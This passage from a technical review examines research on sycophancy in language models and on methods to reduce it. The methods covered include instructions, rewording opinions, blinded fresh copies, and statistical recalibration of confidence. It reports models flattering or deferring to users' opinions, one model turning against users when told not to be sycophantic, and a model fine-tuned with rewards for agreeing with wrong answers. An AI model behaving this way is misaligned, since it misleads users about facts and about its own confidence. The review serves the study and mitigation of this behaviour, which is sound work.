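| None | 16.10 (over 99.9%) | 9.34 (99%) |
| Ignore it, or answer as if you didn't know | above 11 (over 99%) | 2.5 to 6.6 (78% to 96%) |
| Don't be sycophantic | above 11 (over 99%) | −5.94 (5%) |

No instruction had much practical effect on Qwen. Two of them made GPT-4.1 less biased, but the instruction not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user. Bhalla and Gligorić also found that a bare instruction of this kind could backfire.

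An average bias near zero would not have shown that a model was unbiased, because a bias toward one user and a bias against another cancel out in the average even though both users get a distorted answer. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, but GPT-4.1 went against the user in a minority of them even without an instruction.

Instructions have worked better on newer models. *FIGS* (2026), a multi-turn sycophancy benchmark, compares four models with and without a detailed system prompt that contains rules on holding a position under pressure and drawing proportionate conclusions. With the prompt, sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra, from 64.4% to 24.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 42.3% to 18.7% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and from 55.1% to 28.2% for GLM 5.3.

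A stricter, more neutral prompt reduced sycophancy by a further 5 to 18 points, but it also made the models fail more often to validate users when appropriate. Failure rates were 8.2% to 41.8%, compared with at most two failures in 110 samples under the warmer prompt.

The dispute experiment used older models, shorter instructions and one-word answers, which left no room to reason. Any of these could explain why its instructions did worse, so its results are weak evidence that no instruction can work. However, a low sycophancy rate doesn't rule out a bias against the user like GPT-4.1's, so an operator would have to test for both.

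### Attributing the opinion to someone else

Wang and colleagues also attributed the wrong opinion to a third person, such as a professor who believes that the answer is B. This lowered agreement and raised accuracy for all seven models at all three levels of expertise. The table shows the four instruction-trained models, with results for first-person wording before each arrow and third-person wording after it.

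| Model | Agreement, beginner | Agreement, expert | Accuracy, beginner | Accuracy, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0% → 23.5% | 39.5% → 34.1% | 47.5% → 60.5% | 49.6% → 53.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% → 23.9% | 45.8% → 35.3% | 41.7% → 56.5% | 43.3% → 49.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6% → 39.5% | 61.9% → 45.5% | 28.0% → 40.1% | 28.3% → 36.4% |
| OLMoE 7B | 77.9% → 51.4% | 77.8% → 60.6% | 15.1% → 30.2% | 15.3% → 24.9% |

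(The paper gives the average difference between the two wordings as 13.6 points, but its detailed results for all seven models imply about 16.)

When the opinion was attributed to someone else, these four models agreed with an expert 6 to 11 points more often than with a beginner. Wang and colleagues argue that first-person expertise has a weak effect because models don't represent it internally, but that explanation can't apply to third-person opinions. An operator who rewords "As a professor, I believe" should therefore remove the title as well as the "I".

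Some influence remains even in the most favourable case, where a third-person beginner holds the opinion. In that case, Qwen answered 60.5% of the questions correctly and chose the suggested wrong answer 23.5% of the time, compared with about 13% if its errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options. The suggested answer is still in the input, and in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, a repeated wrong answer influenced a model even when it was not attributed to any speaker.

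### Turning a statement into a question

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, tested whether models respond differently when a user asks about a claim instead of asserting it. They started with 40 yes-or-no questions that have no settled answer, on hobbies, social relationships, mental health and medicine. One was whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. From each question they made ten other versions, all about the same claim:

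- two plain statements, one for the claim and one against it
- four beliefs, which begin "I believe" or "The user believes" and support or reject the claim
- four convictions, which begin "I am convinced" or "The user is convinced" and support or reject the claim

The design combines the features systematically to separate the effect of each one. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 440 prompts ten times. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded every reply from 0 to 3 on five aspects of sycophancy, such as flattery and excessive agreement, for a maximum of 15 points.

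Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher. If that figure is a share of the 15-point scale, the gap is 3.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with a median score of 1 across the experiments. The statistical model gives a clearer comparison of the wordings. It estimates a coefficient $\beta$ for each version and describes the chance that a reply scores above some level $k$ as

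$$P(\text{score}>k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta+\text{other effects}-\kappa_k)}},$$

where $\kappa_k$ is a threshold for that level, and the other effects cover the topic, the model, the grader and the length of the reply. If two versions differ by $d$ in their coefficients, the odds of a higher score differ by a factor of $e^d$.

| User's wording | Coefficient | Odds of a higher score, compared with a question |
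|---|---|---|
| Question | −2.93 | 1 |
| Plain statement | −0.14 | 16 times |
| Belief | 0.72 | 38 times |
| Conviction | 0.82 | 43 times |

The odds rise most when the user makes a statement instead of asking a question. Adding "believe" multiplies them by a further 2.4, but replacing belief with conviction multiplies them by only 1.1. Sycophancy does rise with the certainty that the user expresses, as Dubois and colleagues conclude, but an operator who softened "I am convinced" to "I believe" would gain almost nothing. In Tran's experiments on factual questions, too, a hesitant suggestion swayed the model about as much as a firm one.

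Part of the advantage of questions may come from the grading. The rubric penalises uncritical agreement with the user's view, and a neutral question contains no view to agree with. The same reply could look balanced after a question and evasive after a strong opinion. Of the two graders, Claude had about four times GPT-5's odds of giving a higher score, so the absolute scores mean little, although both graders scored every condition.

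The researchers then used the result to reduce sycophancy. In the one-step version, a system prompt told the model to rewrite the user's statement as a question and answer it in the same reply. In the two-step version, one model rewrote the statement and passed only the question to another model to answer. In the control condition, the model repeated the user's statement unchanged before answering, so the extra step can't explain the gain.

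| Treatment of the user's statement | Coefficient | Odds of a higher score, compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat it unchanged (control) | 1.13 | 1 |
| Repeat it and respond "without being sycophantic" | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Rewrite it as a question, one step | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Rewrite it as a question, two steps | −0.55 | 0.19 |

Both versions worked better than the instruction, and the odds with the two-step version were half those with the one-step version. Some of this difference probably arises because the answering model never receives the user's statement in the two-step version, whereas the statement stays in the model's input in the one-step version.

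Changing "I" to "the user" did much less, cutting the odds of a higher score by about a fifth. In the same comparison, the instruction not to be sycophantic cut them by half. Wang and colleagues got a larger effect from third-person wording, but they attributed the opinion to someone other than the user, whereas "the user believes" still identifies the opinion as the user's.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* web page recommends that developers add the rewriting instruction to the system prompt, and that users ask "Is X true?" instead of writing "I believe X is true". This advice is easy to follow and makes sense for questions of judgement. But the experiments used only questions with no factually correct answer, so they can't show whether rewriting makes a model more accurate.

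For factual questions, a yes-or-no rewording may also hide too little of the user's opinion. "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" no longer reveals that the user is sure, but it still supplies Sydney as an answer, and Tran found that the answers models adopt are mostly ones supplied to them. Where possible, an open question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" is safer.

### Asking a copy that never saw the opinion

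*System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023), by Weston and Sukhbaatar, describes an early method for removing an opinion altogether. The model first rewrites the user's message, following an instruction to "extract the part that is unbiased and not their opinion" (quoted in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, 2026). It then answers from the rewritten text. The method made answers more factual and less sycophantic on tasks that contained opinions or irrelevant information.

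The researchers behind the dispute experiment went a step further and returned the result to the original conversation:

1. They replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", using random letters.
2. They sent this version to a fresh copy of the same model, which chose a side without knowing who the user was.
3. They showed the copy's choice to the original model as the result of a tool call, a request that a model sends to outside software.
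4. The original model, which still knew which side was the user's, gave the final answer.

Only the labels changed, so the copy received every fact and argument in both accounts. The user's identity has no bearing on who is right, so hiding it removed no useful information.

Both models mostly deferred to the copy, Qwen2.5 7B in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%. Deferring made them far less biased than any of the instructions had. But they deferred more often when the copy sided with the user.

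| Model | Deferred overall | Deferred when the copy favoured the user | Deferred when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 83% | 76% |

An overall rate has to lie between the rates for its two parts, but Qwen's overall rate of 85% is below both, so its figures can't all describe the same cases. The overall rate may include cases that the split rates leave out, such as those with no instruction to avoid bias, where the models deferred less. GPT-4.1's figures are consistent with each other.

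The split rates make it possible to estimate how much bias remains. Each party is the user in half of the prompts, and the copy can't know which, so its choices should favour the user about half the time. If the model defers at rate $d_1$ when the copy favours the user and $d_2$ when it doesn't, it sides with the user in

$$\tfrac{1}{2}d_1+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-d_2)$$

of all cases. This gives 52.5% for Qwen and 53.5% for GPT-4.1, where an unbiased model would score 50%. The remaining bias was statistically significant under every instruction, but it is small compared with the original one.

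The researchers read the uneven deference as a sign that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they sided with the user even when they could see an unbiased answer. A simpler explanation is that each model weighed the copy's choice against its own inclination, which already favoured the user. It would then follow the copy more often when the two agreed, without intending to please the user. A wish to please the user also doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 overruled the copy in 17% of the cases where the copy had favoured the user.

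An operator who only wants the unbiased answer can skip the fourth step and use the copy's answer. Showing that answer to the original model is mainly useful when the conversation contains evidence that the copy didn't receive.

### Simulated and actual ignorance

Another test by the same researchers shows why the fresh copy matters. They asked models to make decisions about people, such as who should get a scholarship, and tried to remove the influence of race and gender. In one condition, the conversation contained the original description followed by a version without race or gender, which the researchers had written but presented as the model's own work. They then told the model to imagine it had never seen the original and to consider only the edited version.

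The models' answers were still far from those of a copy that had received only the clean version. The researchers had supplied a correct rewrite, so the rewriting can't have been at fault. The original description was still in the input, and the models couldn't fully disregard it. Deferring to a blinded copy brought their answers closer to the blind ones than any other method in the experiment did.

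The same difficulty arises in forecasting. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tests nine models on 470 questions about events that had already been decided, telling them to use only what anyone could have known before a certain date. If this pretence worked, a model would do equally well on events from before and after its training data ended. It didn't work, as the title indicates. A user's opinion is easier to remove than what a model learned in training, because the opinion exists only in the conversation and a fresh context removes it completely.

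Some recent models are better at withholding information. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), models play characters who can't hear certain speech or don't understand a language. In one scene, a character who can't follow Spanish reports that two people were discussing a mirror in a warehouse, because the model can interpret their Spanish. The 11 open models used content the character couldn't hear or understand in most of their replies, although most of these models could identify what the character perceived. Most of the six proprietary models kept to the character's knowledge.

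Simulated ignorance is therefore possible but fragile. For two of the open models and two of the proprietary ones, success depended on incidental details such as the layout of the prompt, and the detail that mattered differed by model. An operator who relies on an instruction would have to retest it whenever the model or the prompt changes, whereas one who uses a fresh context only has to check that the opinion is gone.

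### From choices to confidence

None of the experiments on disputes, questions or third-person wording measures calibration. *When Truth Is Overridden* measures agreement and accuracy, and *Ask Don't Tell* measures how sycophantic a reply looks to a grader. The dispute experiment uses token probabilities, which are a form of confidence, and swapping the labels changed them greatly. But the disputes have no correct answers, so these probabilities can't be checked for accuracy.

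A method that corrects the answer therefore may not correct the confidence. Tran's four signals moved in different directions on the same conversation, so a model told to ignore an opinion could give the answer it would have given without it and still report a distorted confidence. There is no direct evidence on whether the methods that leave the opinion in the input also correct the confidence.

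For a fresh context, part of the answer follows from the design. Let $q$ be the question, $u$ the user's opinion and $c$ the confidence that the procedure returns. If the rewriting removes the opinion completely, then

$$c(q,u)=c(q)\quad\text{for every }u.$$

When the user's opinion is hidden, the model gives the same answer with the same confidence whatever the user thinks, apart from random sampling. Its accuracy, ECE and AUROC therefore match those without pressure. Zhang and colleagues came close to this when they scored later answers against the question alone, which removed most of the rise in Llama's error. Any miscalibration from before the pressure remains, as it did in their test.

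The confidence figure also applies only to the copy's own answer. If the copy answers "Canberra, 80%" and the original model replaces that answer with "Sydney", the operator has no valid figure for Sydney. Asking the original model for one would let the user's opinion affect the figure again, so a fresh copy would have to rate Sydney.

An open question is also safer than "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" when the operator needs a confidence figure, because Kim and Kang's models assigned high confidence to plausible wrong answers supplied in the prompt.

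On factual questions, a procedure that returns the same result for every user opinion $u$ also loses the accuracy a correct user could have added.

### What hiding costs

None of these methods requires token probabilities or access to the model's internals. They differ mainly in how many model calls they make. The calls have to run one after another because each uses the previous result.

| Method | Calls per answer | How it can fail |
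|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore the opinion | 1 | The model follows the opinion anyway or turns against the user |
| Attribution to someone else, in the same reply | 1 | The suggested answer still influences the model |
| Neutral question, in the same reply | 1 | The original message stays in the input |
| Neutral question, rewritten by a separate call | 2 | The rewritten question reveals the opinion |
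| Fresh copy, answer used directly | 2 | The rewriting leaves out evidence or reveals the opinion |
| Fresh copy, result returned to the original model | 3 | As above, or the original model overrules the copy |

The extra delay is roughly the time it takes to generate the rewritten prompt and, in the last case, another answer. In a long conversation, the rewriting call has to process the whole exchange. An operator could save calls by rewriting only messages that contain an opinion, but would need a reliable way to detect them.

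Faulty rewriting is probably the most serious practical problem. Dubois and colleagues print ten examples of statements that a model turned into questions. Five of the statements contain a negation, and three of those five keep it as questions, as in "Is Lionel Messi not the greatest footballer of all time?" A reader can guess the user's opinion from that question, and a model may be able to as well.

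An operator can test for this by writing two versions of a message that differ only in the user's opinion, such as one where the user favours Sydney and one where they favour Canberra. If the rewriting removes the opinion, both versions should produce the same question. The three negated examples would probably fail this test, because the positive version of each statement would produce a question without "not".

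Rewriting can also remove evidence. If the user writes, "It's Sydney, and here is the page from the government's website", the rewritten copy should keep the page. The dispute experiment avoided this problem by changing only the labels, but most messages don't separate opinion from evidence so clearly. In a longer conversation, the opinion may also remain in the model's earlier replies. If the model has already written "You're right, it's Sydney", deleting only the user's message doesn't hide the suggestion.

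Models can't yet be relied on to set up the procedure themselves. In the dispute experiment, both models had a tool for calling a fresh copy, but Qwen almost never used it on the disputes, and GPT-4.1 used it in roughly 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the instruction. When they did call a copy, they often gave it too little information to judge the dispute. The high rates of deference therefore come from prompts the researchers wrote, and a system that let the model write its own would probably do worse.

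An operator can audit this method, which partly offsets these drawbacks. The rewritten prompt and the copy's reply are ordinary text, so the operator can store them, check whether the user's opinion reached the copy, and count how often the original model's final answer differs from the copy's. An instruction to ignore the user's opinion leaves no comparable record, because the operator sees only the final answer.

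## Adjusting for the user's opinion instead of hiding it

Hiding users' opinions also discards the ones that are right. An operator can instead leave the opinion in the model's input and correct the confidence figure afterwards, using records of how often the model is right when users make suggestions.

Sicilia and colleagues measured how much a user's correct opinion helps a model. In their main task, conversation forecasting, a model reads part of a conversation and predicts how it will end, such as whether two people dividing up camping supplies will both be satisfied. Four models answered with no suggestion from the user, with a correct one, and with a wrong one.

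| Model | No suggestion | Always wrong | Always correct | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 16.6% | 93.1% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.6% | 11.4% | 92.4% | 48% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 57.6% | 19.1% | 86.5% | 57% |
| Qwen2 72B | 55.3% | 34.3% | 73.3% | 54% |

The last column follows from the other three. If $n$ is the accuracy without suggestions, $w$ with wrong ones and $r$ with correct ones, leaving suggestions in the input improves accuracy when the share of correct suggestions is above

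$$\frac{n-w}{r-w}.$$

These forecasts have two possible outcomes, so a user who guesses at random is right half the time. For three of the four models, a user's suggestions help only if the user does somewhat better than that.

The break-even point is lower on a set of 3,900 reasoning and exam questions, many with up to ten options. It is 45% for Llama, 40% for Gemma 2 9B and 19% for Mixtral, which gained 30 points from correct suggestions and lost 7 from wrong ones. Mixtral was right 55% of the time on its own, so it could benefit from users who were right much less often than it was. The wrong suggestions were random, though, and a real user's mistakes may be harder to reject.

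### A separate curve for each kind of suggestion

SyRoUP, the correction that Sicilia and colleagues propose, extends the Platt scaling that Zhang and colleagues tested. Let $s$ be the logarithm of the model's confidence signal and $\hat{p}$ the corrected confidence. Ordinary Platt scaling sets the log-odds of $\hat{p}$ to $\alpha s+\beta$ for every answer, and SyRoUP adds two terms that depend on what the user did:

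$$\log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}=\alpha s+\beta+\gamma_{1,k}+\gamma_{2,k}\,s$$

The category $k$ is one of four: the user made no suggestion, made one without stating their confidence, made one and said they were about 20% sure, or made one and said they were about 80% sure. The first added term moves the curve up or down, and the second changes how much weight the signal gets. Together they give each category its own Platt curve, much as MTCal has separate targets for each turn of a conversation.

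Suppose a model gives its answer a token probability of 0.82, so $s$ is about −0.2, and the fitted values are $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$. Without a suggestion, the log-odds are 0.6 and the corrected confidence is 65%. If a suggestion without a stated confidence has $\gamma_1=-0.8$ and $\gamma_2=-1$, the log-odds become 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0, and the same token probability now means 50%. (These values are invented.)

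The user's stated confidence helps the correction because the models largely ignore it. On a question with two possible answers, a reliable user who is 20% sure of one thinks the other is more likely. When every suggestion was wrong, Qwen2 got 35.1% of forecasts right if users said they were 80% sure and 37.9% if they said 20%. Mistral did slightly worse when users said 20% than when they said 80%.

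SyRoUP's categories don't record whether the model's answer matches the user's suggestion. If a user says "it's Sydney", the correction treats a model that still answers Canberra the same as one that switches to Sydney, apart from any difference in the signal. An operator could split each category by whether the answer matches, but Sicilia and colleagues did not test this.

### What the correction gains

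The researchers compare the methods by Brier skill score, which measures how much better a set of confidence figures is than always reporting the average accuracy $\mu$:

$$\text{BSS}=1-\frac{\sum_i(\hat{p}_i-z_i)^2}{\sum_i(\mu-z_i)^2}$$

As before, $z_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A score of 100% is perfect, 0% is no better than reporting the average, and a negative score is worse. The table gives the scores with sequence likelihood as the signal, first for Platt scaling and then for SyRoUP.

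| Share of suggestions that are correct | Conversation forecasting | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.04% → 6.67% | 6.47% → 7.34% |
| 25% | −0.24% → 4.31% | 4.74% → 4.85% |
| 75% | −0.16% → 2.28% | 2.62% → 7.32% |
| 100% | 1.40% → 6.16% | 2.00% → 13.14% |

SyRoUP did better in all eight comparisons, but the scores were low. On forecasting, plain Platt scaling was barely more informative than the average accuracy, and SyRoUP never explained more than 7% of the variation in correctness.

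Much of SyRoUP's gain on question answering may come from knowing the average accuracy with and without a suggestion. When every suggestion was correct, the three models averaged 84% with a suggestion and 57% without. Using those averages as the confidence estimates would give a skill score of about 9%, and SyRoUP beat Platt scaling by 11 points. When a quarter of the suggestions were correct, the averages were 54% and 57%, which would give a skill score of about 0.1%, and SyRoUP's advantage was also 0.1 points. On forecasting, the skill score from the averages matches SyRoUP's advantage less closely. The study doesn't test a version with only the first added term, which would show how much the second contributes.

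The gains mostly disappear when users' stated confidence is unreliable. The reliable users in the next table are right 20% of the time when they say they are 20% sure and 80% of the time when they say 80%. The unreliable users are right half the time, however sure they say they are.

| Signal, conversation forecasting | Reliable users | Unreliable users |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 2.13% → 3.53% | 2.46% → 1.85% |
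| Sequence likelihood | −0.55% → 5.01% | −0.14% → 0.19% |
| Sequence likelihood, when the prompt also asks for confidence | −0.18% → 1.35% | −0.35% → −0.70% |

With unreliable users, SyRoUP did worse than Platt scaling for two of the three signals. The extra terms then have little to learn from the user's stated confidence, and they can fit chance patterns in the training data. Even with reliable users, only the gain for sequence likelihood is clearly larger than the variation between random splits of the data. (Sicilia and colleagues gave different figures for stated confidence in an earlier version of the paper, but with the same pattern.)

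### Why confidence seems to improve after a suggestion

Sicilia and colleagues conclude that confidence estimates are generally robust to suggestions, and often more accurate after them. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite after persuasive messages. The studies disagree mainly because they use different metrics and fit their corrections differently.

The Brier score depends on the model's accuracy as well as the quality of its confidence figures. If a method reports the average accuracy $\bar{z}$ as its confidence in every answer, its Brier score is $\bar{z}(1-\bar{z})$, which is highest at 50% accuracy and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. A user who is always wrong pushes a compliant model's accuracy toward 0%, which makes its errors easier to predict. Sicilia and colleagues offer this explanation, and it can be checked against their accuracy figures for forecasting, averaged over the four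 models.

| Share of suggestions that are correct | Average accuracy | $\bar{z}(1-\bar{z})$ | Fall in Brier score from accuracy alone | Measured fall, sequence likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 56.4% | 0.246 | – | – |
| 0% | 20.3% | 0.162 | 0.084 | 0.099 |
| 25% | 36.8% | 0.233 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| 75% | 70.0% | 0.210 | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| 100% | 86.3% | 0.118 | 0.128 | 0.134 |

The change in accuracy alone accounts for most of the improvement at every level except 25%, where both figures are small. Judging by the table, a method that reported the same confidence for every answer would show nearly the same improvement. This suggests that the lower scores do not also require a signal that still tracks correctness after a suggestion, although the researchers argue that they do.

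The improvement also depends on refitting. Sicilia and colleagues refitted the Platt curve each time they changed the share of correct suggestions, using answers given with and without suggestions. The next table assumes that every suggestion is wrong and that the signal carries no information, so the fitted curve gives every answer the same confidence.

| Answers used to fit the curve | Reported confidence | ECE after wrong suggestions | Brier score after wrong suggestions |
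|---|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions | 56% | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Half without, half with wrong suggestions | 38% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| With wrong suggestions | 20% | 0 | 0.16 |

Without suggestions, the correctly fitted figure of 56% has a Brier score of 0.25. The same wrong suggestions can appear to make confidence worse (0.29) or better (0.19 or 0.16), depending on the fit, even though the confidence never distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one. The middle row, which resembles the study's design, has a score of 0.19, close to the measured 0.186.

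Zhang and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE), which doesn't reward an accuracy near zero, and applied the same Platt curve to every turn. Their users also objected after the model had answered, whereas Sicilia and colleagues put the suggestion in the question. An operator using a fixed correction should therefore expect results closer to those from the persuasion tests. Better scores after refitting show that the model's errors are now predictable on average, which is little help to a user deciding whether to trust one answer.

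When every suggestion was wrong, Qwen2's stated confidence still discriminated somewhat between right and wrong forecasts. The model was right more often on forecasts where its confidence was above 70% than on the rest. The study reports no AUROC, so it is hard to say how much suggestions weaken this discrimination.

### Separating the user from the opinion

SyRoUP learns from correct answers, which don't exist for many questions of judgement. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measure a user's influence without them. They ask a model for the probability of some outcome in three conditions:

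- **No opinion.** The prompt gives a piece of evidence and asks for the probability.
- **A third party's opinion.** A person with a common first name believes in the outcome because of that evidence.
- **The user's opinion.** The prompt is the same, but with "I believe" in place of the name.

In one example, the model estimates the probability that it was moral for Anna to skip her friend's wedding because it was too far away. The evidence is that she supports three children and can't take more days off work. The other tasks are forecasting conversations and judging whether behaviour is socially acceptable, where the evidence is the country.

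An opinion can be evidence, so a rational model may move when it hears one. But the third party gives the same opinion for the same reason, and any further movement when the user holds it is a response to who is speaking. Atwell and colleagues measure this movement in log-odds:

$$\text{user effect}=\log\frac{p_{\text{user}}}{1-p_{\text{user}}}-\log\frac{p_{\text{third}}}{1-p_{\text{third}}}$$

The last column below translates the user effect into a probability, for a case where the model gives 50% after hearing the third party.

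| Model | Effect of third party's opinion | Further effect when it is the user's | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.18 | +0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.32 | +0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 | 52% |

The user effect was statistically significant for all six models but small for the two commercial ones. Adding a third party's opinion shifted GPT-4o-mini four times as much as then changing the opinion's source to the user. Attributing the user's opinion to someone else would therefore remove most of its effect on the small Llama models but little of its effect on GPT-4o-mini.

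The first column is harder to interpret than the second. For forecasting and moral judgements, the prompt without an opinion says "Suppose we know that" the evidence is true, whereas the third party only cites it as a reason. A model might trust the evidence less when the third party cites it, which would hide part of the opinion's effect. The third-party and user prompts use the same wording, so they are easier to compare.

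### Checking the size of an update

*BASIL*'s second measure is the root-mean-square error between the model's estimate and one calculated by Bayes' rule, as in the worked example with an adviser. For that calculation, the model itself supplies the probability of the outcome before the evidence, and the probabilities of the evidence if the outcome does and doesn't happen.

Over all cases, the user's opinion changed this error by only −0.03 to +0.06, because opposite effects cancelled out. When a model's estimate was already above the calculated one, an opinion that raised it further increased the error. When the estimate was too low, such an opinion usually reduced the error. The first result is true by definition, since raising an estimate that is already too high always moves it further away, though Atwell and colleagues present both results as support for a hypothesis. The cancellation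 shows that the average error can change little even when the user's opinion strongly influences the estimates.

A model can also be consistent with Bayes' rule without being calibrated, because it can update perfectly from a badly wrong starting probability and still be wrong. The calculated estimate leaves out the user's opinion, so if the model would otherwise have followed Bayes' rule, this measure counts a shift toward a knowledgeable user as an error.

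The way the researchers ask for a probability also affects the model's error. They tried asking the model how many times out of ten it would say the outcome is true, which takes less computation than sampling. With no opinion in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's error was 0.42 with this question and 0.20 when it stated a probability directly.

### Rescaling and retraining

Atwell and colleagues test a statistical correction for cases where the true outcomes are known. They first calibrate the model's starting probabilities against those outcomes. If this changes a starting probability from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, they adjust the estimate $p$ that the model gave after the evidence by the same ratio of odds:

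$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a model starts at 80% and calibration lowers this to 60%. The odds fall from 4 to 1.5, so the correction multiplies them by 0.375. If the model says 90% after seeing the evidence, the same correction lowers its odds from 9 to 3.4, which gives an estimate of 77%. If the user's opinion had raised the model's figure to 95%, the corrected estimate would be 88%.

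Calibrating only the starting probabilities increased the Bayesian error, while adjusting both estimates reduced it. But the correction can't remove the user's influence. In the example, the opinion multiplies the odds by 2.1 both before and after the correction, because the formula scales both estimates by the same amount. The measured effects barely changed either. GPT-4o-mini's total shift went from 0.398 to 0.402.

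The correction multiplies the model's odds and the Bayesian estimate's odds by the same ratio, so the distance between them in log-odds stays the same, except where probabilities reach 0% or 100%. The error is lower because the probabilities have moved to a different part of the scale, and the model's updating is no better than before.

The researchers also retrained Llama 3.2 1B with two methods, BayesSFT and BayesDPO, and both reduced Bayesian error. For BayesSFT, they selected the 600 estimates closest to Bayes' rule and trained the model to give the same estimate whether the prompt contained no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's. For BayesDPO, they showed the model pairs of candidate estimates and trained it to prefer the one closer to Bayes' rule.

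| Llama 3.2 1B | Third party's opinion | Further effect of the user | Total, one query | Total, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.04 | +1.16 | +1.16 | +0.51 |
| BayesSFT | +0.66 | +0.12 | +0.78 | +0.77 |
| BayesDPO | +0.29 | +0.41 | +0.70 | +0.34 |

BayesSFT removed most of the special treatment of the user, but the model moved toward a third party's opinion instead. When the researchers sampled five estimates per question, the BayesSFT model's total shift was larger than the original model's. BayesDPO reduced the total in both tests and is the more promising of the two. Both results come from a single model, which, when asked once, was the most easily swayed of the six above.

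### Deference in ordinary prose

A model can also defer to a user without stating a number. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measure how strongly a model's ordinary reply supports a claim, and how far that support follows the user's apparent belief. For each of 349 claims, they wrote 32 prompts, some sceptical and some credulous, and discarded any that contained new evidence. Two language models judged what odds a person who had written each prompt or reply would accept on the claim.

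For each claim, they fitted a line

$$\operatorname{logit}(c)=a+b\,\operatorname{logit}(v),$$

where $v$ is the belief the user expresses, $c$ is the belief the reply expresses, and $\operatorname{logit}$ converts a probability to log-odds. The Pander Score is the average slope $b$ multiplied by 100. A score of 20 means that the reply moves about a fifth as far as the user. The table covers six of the 18 models. The instructions ask for a piece of work that assumes the claim is true or false, such as a report or a sign, in cases where getting the claim right matters.

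| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

Every model deferred more to the user when assigned a task than in conversation. A model that would dispute a claim in conversation may include it in a report without comment, so a correction fitted to conversations would be too small for assigned tasks.

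In principle, an operator could use the slope to undo the deference, by subtracting $b\,\operatorname{logit}(v)$ from the log-odds that a reply expresses. Suppose GLM-5.2's reply suggests 70% confidence in a claim that the user seems 90% sure of. With $b=0.28$, the corrected confidence is 56%. Botas and colleagues did not test this use, and the slope is probably too uncertain for it. On conversational prompts, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher when GPT-5.4-mini had written the prompts than when Gemini 3 Flash had, although the ranking of models was much more stable.

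Like Bhalla and Gligorić's score, the Pander Score measures only deference, not accuracy or calibration.

### Correcting a model trained to agree

The corrections so far deal with an opinion in the prompt, but training that rewards agreement might also distort confidence when the prompt contains no opinion. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this on Qwen3 8B. One copy received a reward for agreeing with wrong answers to trivia questions and a smaller one for using words such as "definitely". A second copy was trained on the correct answers, and a third had no extra training. All three then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no user opinion in the prompt.

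The correction, matrix scaling, is a more flexible relative of Platt scaling. It takes the model's probabilities $q$ for the four options and computes

$$\hat{q}=\operatorname{softmax}(W\log q+b),$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ contain 20 numbers, which Sahoo fitted on 200 questions and tested on the other 800.

| Training | ECE, all 1,000 questions | ECE after correction, 800 questions |
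|---|---|---|
| None | 0.097 | 0.060 |
| Correct answers | 0.099 | 0.037 |
| Rewarded for agreement | 0.103 | 0.042 |

The differences before the correction are well within chance (p = 0.38 between the first and last rows), so "calibration collapse" is a risk that the experiment didn't demonstrate. The training may have had little effect on Qwen3, which corrected the planted wrong answer in two of three prompts in a check beforehand.

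Sahoo argues that the remaining gap between 0.042 and 0.037 is damage that the correction can't undo. But the gap is only 0.005, and the paper reports no significance test for it. The model trained to agree also ended up better calibrated than the one with no extra training. It did have the higher error at six of the seven sizes of fitting set that Sahoo tried, which supports the argument, but these comparisons reuse the same questions and trained models, so they are far from independent. Longer training might still cause damage that the correction can't undo.

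### Labels, user records and drift

SyRoUP adds no model calls and almost no computation. Its main requirement is labelled data. Sicilia and colleagues write that ordinary Platt scaling can work with fewer than 100 labelled answers. SyRoUP's four curves would probably need several times as many, because each kind of suggestion needs its own examples. When Sahoo used only 50 questions to fit 20 numbers, the corrected error was 0.077 for the model trained to agree and 0.108 for the one trained on correct answers. Both errors were much lower with 150 or 200 questions.

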